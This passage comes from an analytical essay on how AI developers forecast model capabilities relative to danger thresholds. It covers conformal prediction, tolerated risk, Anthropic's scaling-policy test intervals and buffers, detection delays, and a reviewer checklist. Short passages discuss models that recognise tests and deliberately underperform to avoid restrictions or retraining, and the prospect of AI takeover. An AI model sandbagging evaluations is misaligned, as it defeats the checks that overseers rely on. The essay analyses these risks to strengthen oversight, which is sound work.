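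A forecaster's stated range is not enough to determine which curve is right. Part of the increase to 1.8 percent arises because, at the same scale, the heavy-tailed curve is also slightly wider in the middle. If it is narrowed so that its 80th percentile is 40 hours, as Cotra's was, the chance of crossing is still about 1.3 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the median and the 80th percentile but differ more than tenfold on the risk that matters for the decision to continue.

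Cotra's own revision shows how much a figure like 0.09 percent can change. By early March she expected a year-end horizon of more than 100 hours. With a median of 100 hours and the same spread, the chance of passing 160 hours would have been about 22 percent. The working-week figure reported later in the year suggests that horizons stayed well below 160 hours, so a developer that relied on the January forecast would not have passed 160 hours. But a probability that can change this much in under two months is not precise to a tenth of a percent.

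### What a short record can support

A developer can avoid assuming a probability distribution for its forecast errors by using conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns past errors into guarantees about the next one. The errors must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. For example, the largest of ten errors should be no more likely than any other to be the latest.

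Under that assumption, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the tenth has a 1/10 chance of exceeding the previous nine. In general, the next error exceeds the largest of n past errors with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if ties are possible. This holds whether the errors are normal, skewed or heavy-tailed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a more general result for any exchangeable list of numbers.

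Nine past forecasts therefore support a claim of 10 percent at best. A claim of 1 percent needs 99 past forecasts, and one of 0.1 percent needs 999. At one new model every three months, collecting them would take almost 25 years and almost 250 years respectively. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard conformal method, which treats the unknown next error as possibly infinite and gives it a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past errors. With nine past errors that weight is 10 percent, so a developer that wants to limit the chance of crossing to 1 percent gets an infinite margin.

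Assuming normal errors gives a finite answer, but a short record still makes it larger because the developer must estimate both the bias and the spread from the same few errors. JCGM notes that a t distribution should replace the normal one when samples are small. The table shows this effect for a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

| Tolerated chance of crossing | Margin beyond the bias if bias and spread are known exactly | Margin if both are estimated from nine forecasts | Margin from nine forecasts with no assumed shape |
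|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10.5 points | 12.1 points | The largest of the nine errors |
| 1 percent | 19.1 points | 25.0 points | None: needs 99 forecasts |
| 0.1 percent | 25.3 points | 38.9 points | None: needs 999 forecasts |

At 0.1 percent, the figures in the third column depend on the developer's assumption that errors far larger than any it has seen follow a normal distribution. Nine observations are too few to test this assumption. It might be reasonable for training loss, where the errors have many small causes, but it is harder to defend for hacking ability, where one new method can produce most of the error.

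A developer might try to collect 99 errors faster by forecasting many small models, or many benchmarks at once. Errors on small models can show whether the fitting method works, but they are not exchangeable with the error on a run larger than any before it, because that run is known to differ from the others in size. Errors on many benchmarks for the same model tend to be correlated, so a hundred of them may contain little more information than one.

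### How a new kind of training breaks the guarantee

Even the 10 percent claim fails if the next model differs from the earlier ones in a way that affects the errors. Suppose the nine past forecasts were for models trained mainly to predict text, and the tenth is for the first model with a long period of reinforcement learning. That difference is a good reason to expect the tenth error to be the largest, so the chance of this is more than one in ten.

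Barber and colleagues calculate how much of the guarantee could be lost. The loss depends on how much swapping the newest error with an old one in the list could change the probability of any event. If every such swap could change a probability by up to 10 percentage points, a developer with nine past errors could lose up to 9 points of its guarantee, so its 10 percent chance of a record error would become at most 19 percent. If the new kind of training could produce errors unlike any before, the possible loss is so large that the guarantee is worthless. In real data on electricity use in Australia, they also found that intervals meant to be right 90 percent of the time fell far short of that for a substantial period.

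Their remedy is to give recent errors more weight. This helps when conditions drift slowly, but it reduces the evidence available from an already short record. If each forecast counts 80 percent as much as the one after it, and the newest past forecast counts as 80 percent of a full observation, nine forecasts count as about three and a half. The strongest claim they support then allows about a 22 percent chance of being wrong, instead of 10 percent.

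Other methods guarantee accuracy only on average over a long series of forecasts. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that forecasters can fall back on one such method, an online method by Gibbs and Candès, after a large and unknown shift in the data. An average guarantee suits an electricity company, which can make up for a week of poor forecasts with wider intervals the next week, but it doesn't help a developer if its model crosses the threshold during a week of poor forecasts.

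The developer can't rely on its record to reveal the change either. The usual test ranks the newest error against the others by how extreme it is. With ten errors in total, the newest has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most extreme even if nothing has changed, so the test can never reach the conventional 5 percent significance level. The developer has to judge from what it knows about the training methods whether the old errors still apply, and that judgement carries no statistical guarantee.

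### Who sets the tolerated probability

People can get different answers from the formula C/(C + L) because they bear different losses. The company loses money and time if it pauses needlessly, while much of the loss from a disaster falls on people outside it. If L is 1,000 times C but the company would bear only a tenth of that loss, even a careful calculation based on its own interests gives a tolerance of about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

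Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that companies should do so only if regulators do not. They also want the limit set in advance, because a company that has already seen its risk estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. In measurement, ILAC similarly expects the customer and the laboratory to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, and the customer, who bears the risk of a wrong result, specifies the rule.

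Other industries set much lower limits than 0.1 percent, though those limits apply to actual harm, not to crossing a warning line. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The paper tentatively suggests that AI companies choose limits in that range until a government or industry body sets a standard.

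A developer can convert such a limit into a tolerated crossing probability by dividing it by the chance that a crossing leads to disaster and by the number of decisions it makes each year. Suppose one unprepared crossing in 100 would kill at least 1,000 people, and the developer makes four decisions a year. The loosest limit in the survey then allows a crossing probability of 1 in 400 per decision, and the strictest allows 1 in 400 million. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the developer would need margins of about 23 and 48 points, respectively. The margin only about doubles for a limit a million times stricter because a normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, and no developer has a record that could confirm that they are.

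The time period matters because small risks accumulate. A developer that accepts a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold at each of ten decisions has nearly a 10 percent chance of crossing it at least once, if the risks are independent. Several developers, each within its own limit, could together pose more risk than a regulator would accept. Some regulators tighten their limits faster than the potential death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit that becomes 10,000 times stricter when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold.

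There are good arguments against turning these calculations into an automatic rule. The chance that a crossing leads to disaster is a guess, since there have been few incidents to learn from. A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low risk estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they can test. The tolerated crossing probability is a compromise between risk limits and capability thresholds, because the developer needs to forecast capability but only has to judge roughly how bad a crossing would be.

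A developer also has options between continuing a training run unchanged and stopping it. Many industries set an upper limit on risk that nobody may exceed and a lower one below which no further action is necessary. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer in this middle range could continue training with stronger security and more frequent tests. Using two limits suits the quality of the evidence better than a single threshold of 0.1 percent, since few developers could tell which side of that threshold they are on.

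### Whether anyone can be 99.9 percent sure

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that nobody can be this confident. When GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were the latest models, Dickens was fairly sure that the next generation would be safe, but did not think anyone could put the chance that it would set humanity on a path to extinction below 0.4 percent. The curves that relate training to capability might soon have an unexpected bump. Current models might be hiding some of their abilities during tests. People might be wrong about how much capability a takeover requires. There might also be a mistake nobody has thought of. Dickens would not be more than 99.9 percent confident in ruling out any one of these four possibilities, and four chances of 0.1 percent add up to 0.4 percent.

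Adding these numbers gives the chance that at least one assumption is false, not the chance of disaster. A model could do much better than its curve predicted and still be far from able to take over. If one false assumption in ten led to disaster, the chance of disaster would be 0.04 percent. The 99.9 percent figures are also judgements, and someone who chose 99 percent would get a total ten times as high. Very high confidence is possible in principle when the margin is very large. Dickens allowed that people could perhaps be more than 99.99 percent sure that the next model would be less intelligent than the smartest human, but did not find this reassuring enough, because a model can work faster than people and copy itself.

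Still, the argument exposes a weakness in every calculation above. A formula gives the correct probability only if it describes the world. In the time-horizon example, the chance of crossing was 0.09 percent with normal errors. If there is a 0.4 percent chance that the method is wrong, and half of those cases end in a crossing, the total is about 0.29 percent, nearly three times a tolerance of 0.1 percent. More precise forecasts could not bring the total below 0.2 percent. A larger margin could, because the model would be less likely to cross even when the method fails.

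The generation of AI models that Dickens was writing about has since arrived without leading to a takeover. That is almost no evidence for or against the estimate, since a 0.4 percent risk would leave the world unharmed 249 times out of 250.

Pausing has drawbacks too, since it delays the benefits of better models and competitors may not wait. A pause is worth only the danger it removes, and waiting six weeks doesn't reveal a bump in a curve or an unknown mistake. If a pause reduced the risk of disaster from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, it would be worthwhile only if the disaster were more than 1,000 times as bad as the pause. If developers considered only the size of the loss, a loss as large as extinction would make the tolerated probability so small that none of them could ever continue, however careful they were.

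That reply is weaker than it appears, because most people would consider extinction far more than 1,000 times as bad as a six-week delay. It does show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pause, and that the developer has to use the time for something that reduces the risk, such as better security, better elicitation or a test of whether the model hides its abilities.

Safeguards prepared in advance reduce L, the loss from an unprepared crossing, and therefore the precision the developer needs. Suppose L is 1,000 times C, the loss from a needless pause, and forecasts are unbiased with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If safeguards already in place would prevent 90 percent of the loss, L falls to 100 times C, the tolerated probability rises to about 1 percent, and the necessary margin shrinks from 25 points to 19. The developer with a 15-point margin could continue if its safeguards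 would prevent about 97 percent of the loss.

For many developers this may be easier than improving the forecast. To reach 0.1 percent with a 15-point margin and no extra safeguards, a developer would have to reduce the error from 8.2 points to 4.9, and then collect enough forecasts to show it. Tighter security around the weights would help however capable the model turned out to be. But a model that unexpectedly crosses the threshold can also defeat the safeguards, if the developer designed and tested them on weaker models. The 97 percent figure therefore has to hold for a model strong enough to have crossed, which the developer has not yet been able to test.

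## Testing during the run to shorten what must be forecast

A developer with a poor forecasting record can avoid relying on a long-range forecast by dividing the run into stages and testing the model after each one, so each forecast only has to reach the next test. The test interval is the amount of training or time allowed between tests.

Suppose a developer plans to raise effective compute 64-fold, which is six doublings, and typically misjudges the resulting gain by a fifth. A forecast for the whole run would typically be off by 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, each forecast covers only two doublings, and the typical error falls to 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.32. Each forecast starts from the latest test result, so errors don't build up from one stage to the next.

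Frequent testing is the best reply to doubts about long-range forecasts, because it works even if the doubts are justified. But it reduces only the forecast error, which is one of the three errors that a margin has to cover. In the earlier example, the three errors together came to 10.2 points. Even if testing eliminated the forecast error, 6.4 points would remain, and the margin needed for a 1 percent chance of crossing would fall from 24 points to 15.

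### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in the tools around the model. It aimed to set its warning level below the threshold by a "safety buffer" of 6x effective compute. Because this buffer was larger than the 4x interval between tests, training could continue during testing.

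Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were only meant to inform executives and the board, and whether training had to stop depended on the test results.

If a model triggered a warning test and the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. If it found that the test was too cautious, it would write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

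### How precisely Anthropic had to know the threshold's position

Anthropic published no calculation of the risk this scheme left, but its numbers are enough to make one. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, and the threshold is 6x further on. By the next test the model has trained 4x further, so the threshold is still a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 away.

If errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the margin formula limits their standard deviation to ln(1.5)/2.33 ≈ 0.174 for a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold. That is a factor of about 1.19. Anthropic would have had to estimate that the threshold was about 6x above the warning level, with the true multiple falling between 5.0x and 7.1x about two times in three.

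That is a very demanding standard for estimating the distance between a test score and a danger described in words. If the standard deviation were a factor of 2, a model just below the warning level would have about a 28 percent chance of reaching the dangerous level before the next test. Most models would be further below the warning level. If the model is equally likely to be anywhere from just below that level to 4x below it, on a log scale, the average chance is about 9 percent.

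Post-training improvements use up more of the buffer. Anthropic informally estimates them at 3x a year, or 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32x over three months. If training contributes a full 4x, a model could gain 4 × 1.32 ≈ 5.3x between tests, which is just inside the buffer. Over six months, post-training contributes 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.73x, for a total of 6.9x, and the model could pass the threshold before anyone tested it again. With the same 4x from training, the buffer lasts about 4.4 months.

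| Growth between two tests | Total | Room left in a 6x buffer | Precision needed for a 1 percent chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x from training | 2x | 3x | 1.60x |
| 4x from training | 4x | 1.5x | 1.19x |
| 4x from training, three months of post-training gains at 3x a year | 5.3x | 1.14x | 1.06x |
| 4x from training, six months of post-training gains at 2x a year | 5.7x | 1.06x | 1.03x |
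| 4x from training, six months of post-training gains at 3x a year | 6.9x | None | Impossible |

These totals may count some gains twice. Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning in principle, but the example measure it gave was the model's loss on a test set, which would miss most gains from better tools. Stein-Perlman also suspected that 3x a year was too high. At 2x a year, a six-month interval would stay just inside the buffer.

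Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. With a 6x buffer, OpenAI's interval would leave a 3x margin and Google DeepMind's would leave none, so Google DeepMind would need a considerably larger buffer for the same protection. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need tests after every 2x increase.

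### The move to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the 4x trigger but extended the three-month limit to six months. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. A hurried test with poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and running it twice as often does not correct the error.

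Anthropic later dropped the 6x buffer, a scheme that needed to place the threshold to within about 1.19x. It still considered a fixed buffer a goal, but wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. It instead required an argument that the model was far enough from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how further training and research would change the model's results.

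The decision to continue therefore depended again on a forecast, though a shorter one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the forecast to cover the time until the next full round of tests and to account for any improvement in widely available elicitation methods. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk.

Anthropic had estimated average growth of 35x a year from 2018 to 2024, including gains from post-training. At that pace, six months would bring growth of about 5.9x, which the old buffer would just have covered. The longer interval was therefore not reckless for a company moving at the average pace with models far from danger. At twice that pace, six months would bring 35x, far more than the old buffer would have covered.

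The limit was also looser than it looked, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full round of tests. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that if these checks came two months apart, one could fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half. With 4x from training and 3x a year from post-training, the total by then would be 7.9x. He thought six months was fine for models at the time, but expected to be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

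One commenter on his post noted that Anthropic had exceeded the old three-month limit by three days. At 3x a year, post-training progress over three days is less than 1 percent, so the delay hardly mattered. The commenter suggested that it happened because the old rule seemed to require testers to finish by the deadline, although nobody could be sure how long the tests would take.

### Smaller steps near a threshold

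The May 2025 version (2.2) let Anthropic shorten the interval if tests showed that a model was just below a threshold. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could then limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready. The policy said the officer "may choose" to do this, so it was not required.

A smaller step helps only if the developer knows fairly well where the threshold is. Suppose the developer estimates that the threshold is 2x away and accepts a 1 percent chance of crossing it. If the estimate's standard deviation is 1.19x, the developer can train 1.33x further. If the standard deviation is 1.5x, the developer needs a margin of 2.6x, so it should not train any further, however small the step.

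Another clause in version 2.2 avoided this problem by using a finished model as the limit, so staff would not need to estimate how far away the danger was. If a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic had not yet met that standard, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater capability. Staff would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and pause training when the new model reached the same effective compute.

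This rule is easier to apply than one that depends on a forecast, but it only takes effect after an earlier model has reached the level that requires more security. It also assumes that two models with the same effective compute are about equally dangerous. A model trained on better hacking data could be better at hacking than the earlier one despite having less effective compute. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the whole scheme with risk reports published every three to six months.

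### Seeing an ability before it appears

Researchers have tried two ways of getting more information out of a model that still fails every test of an ability.

The first is the method mentioned earlier, which Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced in 2024 to predict an ability in models with up to 4x more compute. A small model that does no better than guessing on a task may start to succeed after researchers fine-tune it on examples of that task. The more examples they use, the weaker the model in which the ability first appears. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on varying numbers of examples and fitted a curve to the points at which the ability appeared. They then extended the curve to predict when models without fine-tuning would acquire it.

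"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" used fairly small open models and four standard benchmarks, including general knowledge and school maths. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to 4x more compute would have the ability a benchmark tests. That matches Anthropic's test interval, so in the best case a developer could learn at one test whether an ability would appear before the next. For hacking or weapons, however, the developer would need good examples of the dangerous task. It would deliberately create a more dangerous version of its model by training on them, and would have to secure that version too.

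The second way is to watch the network for a precursor of the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests this on induction, the ability to recognise that part of a text is repeating and copy what came next. The precursor is a component that looks back at the previous word or word fragment. In 30 runs of a two-layer model, the precursor typically gave 975 training steps of warning, while an alarm based on training loss gave 50. Both ranked the runs equally well by when the ability would appear, but the loss alarm went off when the ability was already appearing.

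A precursor can also raise false alarms. In one experiment, models learned an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for something other than induction. The precursor appeared in all ten runs where induction could not form. All ten false alarms disappeared when the test also required an early change in the model's behaviour. A developer training one very large model can't easily discover such a problem, because it has no comparable runs in which the ability is blocked.

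The warning is also short compared with a 4x interval. The ability appears at only about 1.19 times the precursor's point in training (the match with the earlier 1.19x is a coincidence), so if tests were 4x apart, one would fall between the precursor and the ability about one time in eight. A developer would need to check the network almost continuously, which is feasible because the check can be automated and doesn't require fine-tuning the model or recruiting experts.

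These results all concern one simple ability. The researcher also found that the precursor appeared before the ability in public models from three families, none larger than about a billion parameters, but could not tell from those models whether the precursor predicts when the ability will appear in an individual run.

### Testing a half-trained model

A model halfway through training is hard to test because it has not had the post-training that turns it into a useful agent. It may fail a hacking task because it can't follow the instructions or use the tools, even though it has already learned most of what the task requires. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, along with the possibility that performance might not rise in proportion to compute mid-run. It promised to fine-tune the unfinished model before testing it, and said it might later give such models the full fine-tuning.

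That original policy counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with extra post-training that cost less than 1 percent of the training run. This sensibly allowed for a thief who stole the weights and improved them. But a long period of reinforcement learning can cost far more than 1 percent, and then a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

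Reinforcement learning also makes the 4x trigger harder to apply. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining using data on subjects such as coding and science. It tracked later improvements by elapsed time, with a six-month limit, because it had no better measure of them. Suppose a month of reinforcement learning improves a model's hacking as much as 10x more pretraining would. The pretraining measure would not change and the six-month limit would still be five months away, even though the gain would exceed the old 6x buffer.

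Regular automated hacking tests during reinforcement learning could catch such a jump, but only if the developer runs them often enough and includes tasks hard enough to show it. The 4x trigger in the 2025 policy referred to automated tests in risky areas.

Testing also takes time. Anthropic wanted each full round of tests and the decision that followed to take about a month, and METR's process alone usually takes at least one or two weeks. On a fixed number of chips, the compute spent in a run grows in proportion to the time elapsed. If a model reaches the 4x point on day 80, it will use up the remaining factor of 1.5 on day 120, so the testers have 40 days. If it reaches that point on day 20, they have only 10 days.

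A month of testing fits within a factor of 1.5 only if the run has already lasted about two months, and even then it would use up the whole margin for error. If training grew only 1.2x during the tests, a factor of 1.25 would remain, and the required precision would tighten from 1.19x to 1.10x. The developer can avoid this by pausing training while it tests, but this delays the run at every interval. Running quick automated tests often, and pausing only when one raises concern, would cause less delay. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for such stages, reserving the expensive tests for models that did well on simple ones.

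### How late a warning can come

Even a well-timed test can miss an ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulated how long developers might take to notice that a model had crossed a line. They placed capability on a scale from 0 to 10, set the line at 5, and let capability rise by one unit per step. The quality of the tests is a detection rate, r, for each level of danger. If the rate is constant, the chance that testers still haven't noticed the crossing when the model is d units past the line is:

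e^(−r × d)

With good tests, the average delay was 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it was 1.5 steps, and the testers missed the crossing altogether in just under 10 percent of cases. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce these results.

The researchers then reduced the number of tests above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder ones. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10 percent with the good tests and 40 percent with the weaker ones. When they moved the line above level 6, it rose to more than 80 percent with either set. Warning tests leave the same gap if they are much easier than the dangerous capability itself.

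Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, but their model can be applied to Anthropic's scheme. If one step is a 4x increase in effective compute, a 6x buffer is about 1.3 steps. If the line in their model is the warning level, then with the weaker tests an AI model would have about a 52 percent chance of reaching the capability threshold before testers noticed that it had passed the warning level. With the good tests, the chance would still be about 8 percent. A buffer therefore has to cover both the training between tests and the possibility that testers miss a warning.

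How testers combine their results also affects how soon they detect that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated tests every three months until 2030, with time horizons doubling about every seven months and a threshold at roughly 12 days of human work. Longer tasks cost more to run, so a tester with too little money dropped the hardest ones first. A tester who used a weighted score based on the share of tasks solved then detected the crossing late or not at all. METR's method, which fits a curve to success rates, caused no such delay, even on a small budget.

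This result supports METR's method, but the simulation's design favoured that method because the simulated models' success rates followed the same kind of curve that it fits. Bova gave every simulated model the same slope, although real models' slopes varied considerably. Fitting a better curve can save money, but it can't fully replace difficult tasks, as METR's very wide estimate for Opus 4.6 showed.

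### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can on the tests. A model that can detect that it is being tested might deliberately do badly, perhaps to avoid restrictions or retraining. Anthropic raised this possibility in 2023 for models two safety levels above those it then had. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company declined to guarantee that it could always rule out sabotage by its models, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

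Frequent testing is a poor defence against a model that recognises tests and holds back. If each of three tests has an independent 20 percent chance of missing an ability, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1 percent. But if the tests miss it because the model holds back, it may do so in all three, and the chance may stay near 20 percent. A long series of low scores would then make the developer more confident even though the model is no safer.

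Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task may bring out an ability it was hiding, since the training rewards success. Signals from inside the network could also help, because they do not depend on the model's answers. But in the experiment with the artificial language, the internal signal was reliable only when combined with a measure of behaviour, and a model that recognised the test could distort that measure.

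## Judging a developer's case for continuing

A developer usually makes its own forecast, runs its own tests and decides whether to continue training. An outside reviewer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a nonprofit like METR, then has to judge whether the argument supports the decision. The reviewer can do this by comparing the developer's past forecast errors with the margin between its current forecast and the capability level at which training should stop, without making a better forecast.

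### Seven questions for a reviewer

The order matters, because nobody can state a margin without a unit, or judge the size of an error without a margin.

1. Which threshold does the case concern, and in what unit does the developer measure the distance to it? A good answer would be 60 percent on a named set of hacking tasks, with stated tools and a stated budget, plus evidence that models below that score can't do serious damage. A bad answer pairs a threshold in words with a score on a much easier test and offers nothing to connect them.
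2. How large is the margin? The developer should have written down its forecast before the run, with a range, for the finished model after post-training and strong elicitation. "Sufficiently far below the threshold" is not a margin.
3. How large were past errors, and which forecasts do they come from? The reviewer should see every forecast the developer has made on this test, including the embarrassing ones. Accurate forecasts of training loss are no answer if the threshold is about hacking.
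4. In which direction did the errors lean? Each error needs its sign. The developer should correct for the average and explain whether the next model's training is too different for the old errors to be a guide. A bad answer gives only the average size of the errors, which is the same for a model that keeps falling short and one that keeps overshooting.
5. What chance of crossing the threshold unprepared does the developer accept, and who chose it? A good answer is a number, or a ratio of harms, that someone fixed before seeing the forecast. It is a bad sign if the company first calculated the risk and then called it acceptable.
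6. When does the next test come? The developer should set both a date and an amount of training, act on whichever comes first, and show that the margin will last until then even at the fastest plausible growth. A date chosen when progress was slower is a bad answer.
7. What happens if the results are unclear? A good answer names the safeguards that take effect by default and the person who must order them. A promise to investigate while training goes on is a bad one.

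Suppose a developer reports a margin of 15 points below the threshold and a typical forecast error of about 6. The reviewer asks for the individual errors and gets −2, +3, +4, +7 and +13. The forecasts were 5 points too low on average, so only 10 points of margin remain, and the errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, and the reviewer allows for having only five of them, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 9 percent. A developer that tolerates at most a 1 percent chance should not continue on this evidence.

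A developer that has a poor forecasting record or can't state its forecast error may still have a sound case for continuing if it tests often and has stronger safeguards ready to switch on. If it has neither a usable forecast nor a plan for unclear results, the reviewer has no basis for approving the run.

### What existing rules ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to do four things to show that a model was far enough from a threshold: map the likely threats, test the model, demonstrate that realistic attackers with enough resources could not get dangerous results out of it, and forecast how likely further training and elicitation were to raise its scores before the next full round of tests. The forecasts were informal, and Anthropic did not yet consider them reliable enough for judging risk, which is what a developer needs them for when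 deciding whether to continue training.

The policy handled unclear results much better. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed that threshold. But a model counted as safely below if it was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training methods. When a model turns out far more capable than forecast, a surprising advance is often the reason, so a case could meet this standard and still leave out the forecast errors that matter most.

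In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the 6x buffer it had promised, and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. It saw minimal risk in this while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the fixed safety levels with published risk reports, in which the company argues that the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A written argument gives a reviewer more to examine than a pass-or-fail result, but it also gives the developer more freedom to choose the unit and the standard of proof. Anthropic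 acknowledged that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

Version 3.0 also cited competition as a reason not to promise to pause alone. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

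The argument from competition is serious, but it bears on only one of the seven questions. Competitors can make a needless pause more harmful and reduce the harm that a pause would prevent, and both effects raise the tolerated crossing probability. They do not make the developer's model less capable or its forecast more accurate. Suppose an unprepared crossing would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, and competitors would cause half of that harm anyway. The tolerated probability rises from about 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent, still far below the 9 percent in the example. A reviewer should ask a developer that relies on this argument how much of the harm it expects to occur even if it pauses.

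Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the argument about competitors and defines the threshold for AI research more precisely. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, so a forecast alone can trigger it before the doubling happens.

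The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a measured forecast error. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, which can be a range or a probability distribution. However, the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so two signatories with the same record of accuracy could choose very different ones.

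In its template for safety policies, METR asks developers to forecast the amount of compute at which their models will pass each threshold. Such a forecast is easy to score later, because the developer knows how much compute it had used when a model first passed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and acting on doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the lower of its weapons thresholds, which concerns help for people with only a basic technical background, but it could not rule this out either. It applied its stronger set of safeguards (ASL-3) anyway. These include automated filters against dangerous requests and security meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic had written in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that there might be a long period when models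 were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

Acting on doubt works because switching on safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. Suppose a pause would mean a loss of 100 units and an unprepared crossing would cause 1,000 units of avoidable loss. The developer should then pause only if the chance of a crossing is above 10 percent, so forecasts of 5 and 15 percent lead to opposite decisions. If safeguards could prevent the same loss for a sacrifice of 1 unit, switching them on would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.1 percent. Forecasts of 5, 15 and 80 percent would then all lead to the same decision, so the developer would only have to know that the risk is not negligible.

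A developer that relies on safeguards because its forecasts are poor needs to check the safeguards at least as carefully as it would have checked the forecasts, since safeguards can fail without the developer noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its filters for the category covering known chemical and biological weapons. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had not noticed it at the time.

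A forecast is also needed at the next threshold. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to confirm that a model with ASL-3 safeguards did not need ASL-4, the level above. For weapons, that meant showing that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic had not yet fully specified the ASL-4 safeguards and planned to add more in a later update. If it had been unable to rule out the higher threshold as well, it would have had to improvise equivalent protection, withdraw the model or stop training. The loss from acting on doubt would then have been closer to 100 units than to 1.

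Anthropic took a similar approach to AI research in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model. A model that crossed the threshold would have required an argument about that risk anyway, so Anthropic again accepted a requirement without first proving that a model had triggered it. However, a report only describes the risk and does not reduce it as a filter or better security would.

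### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

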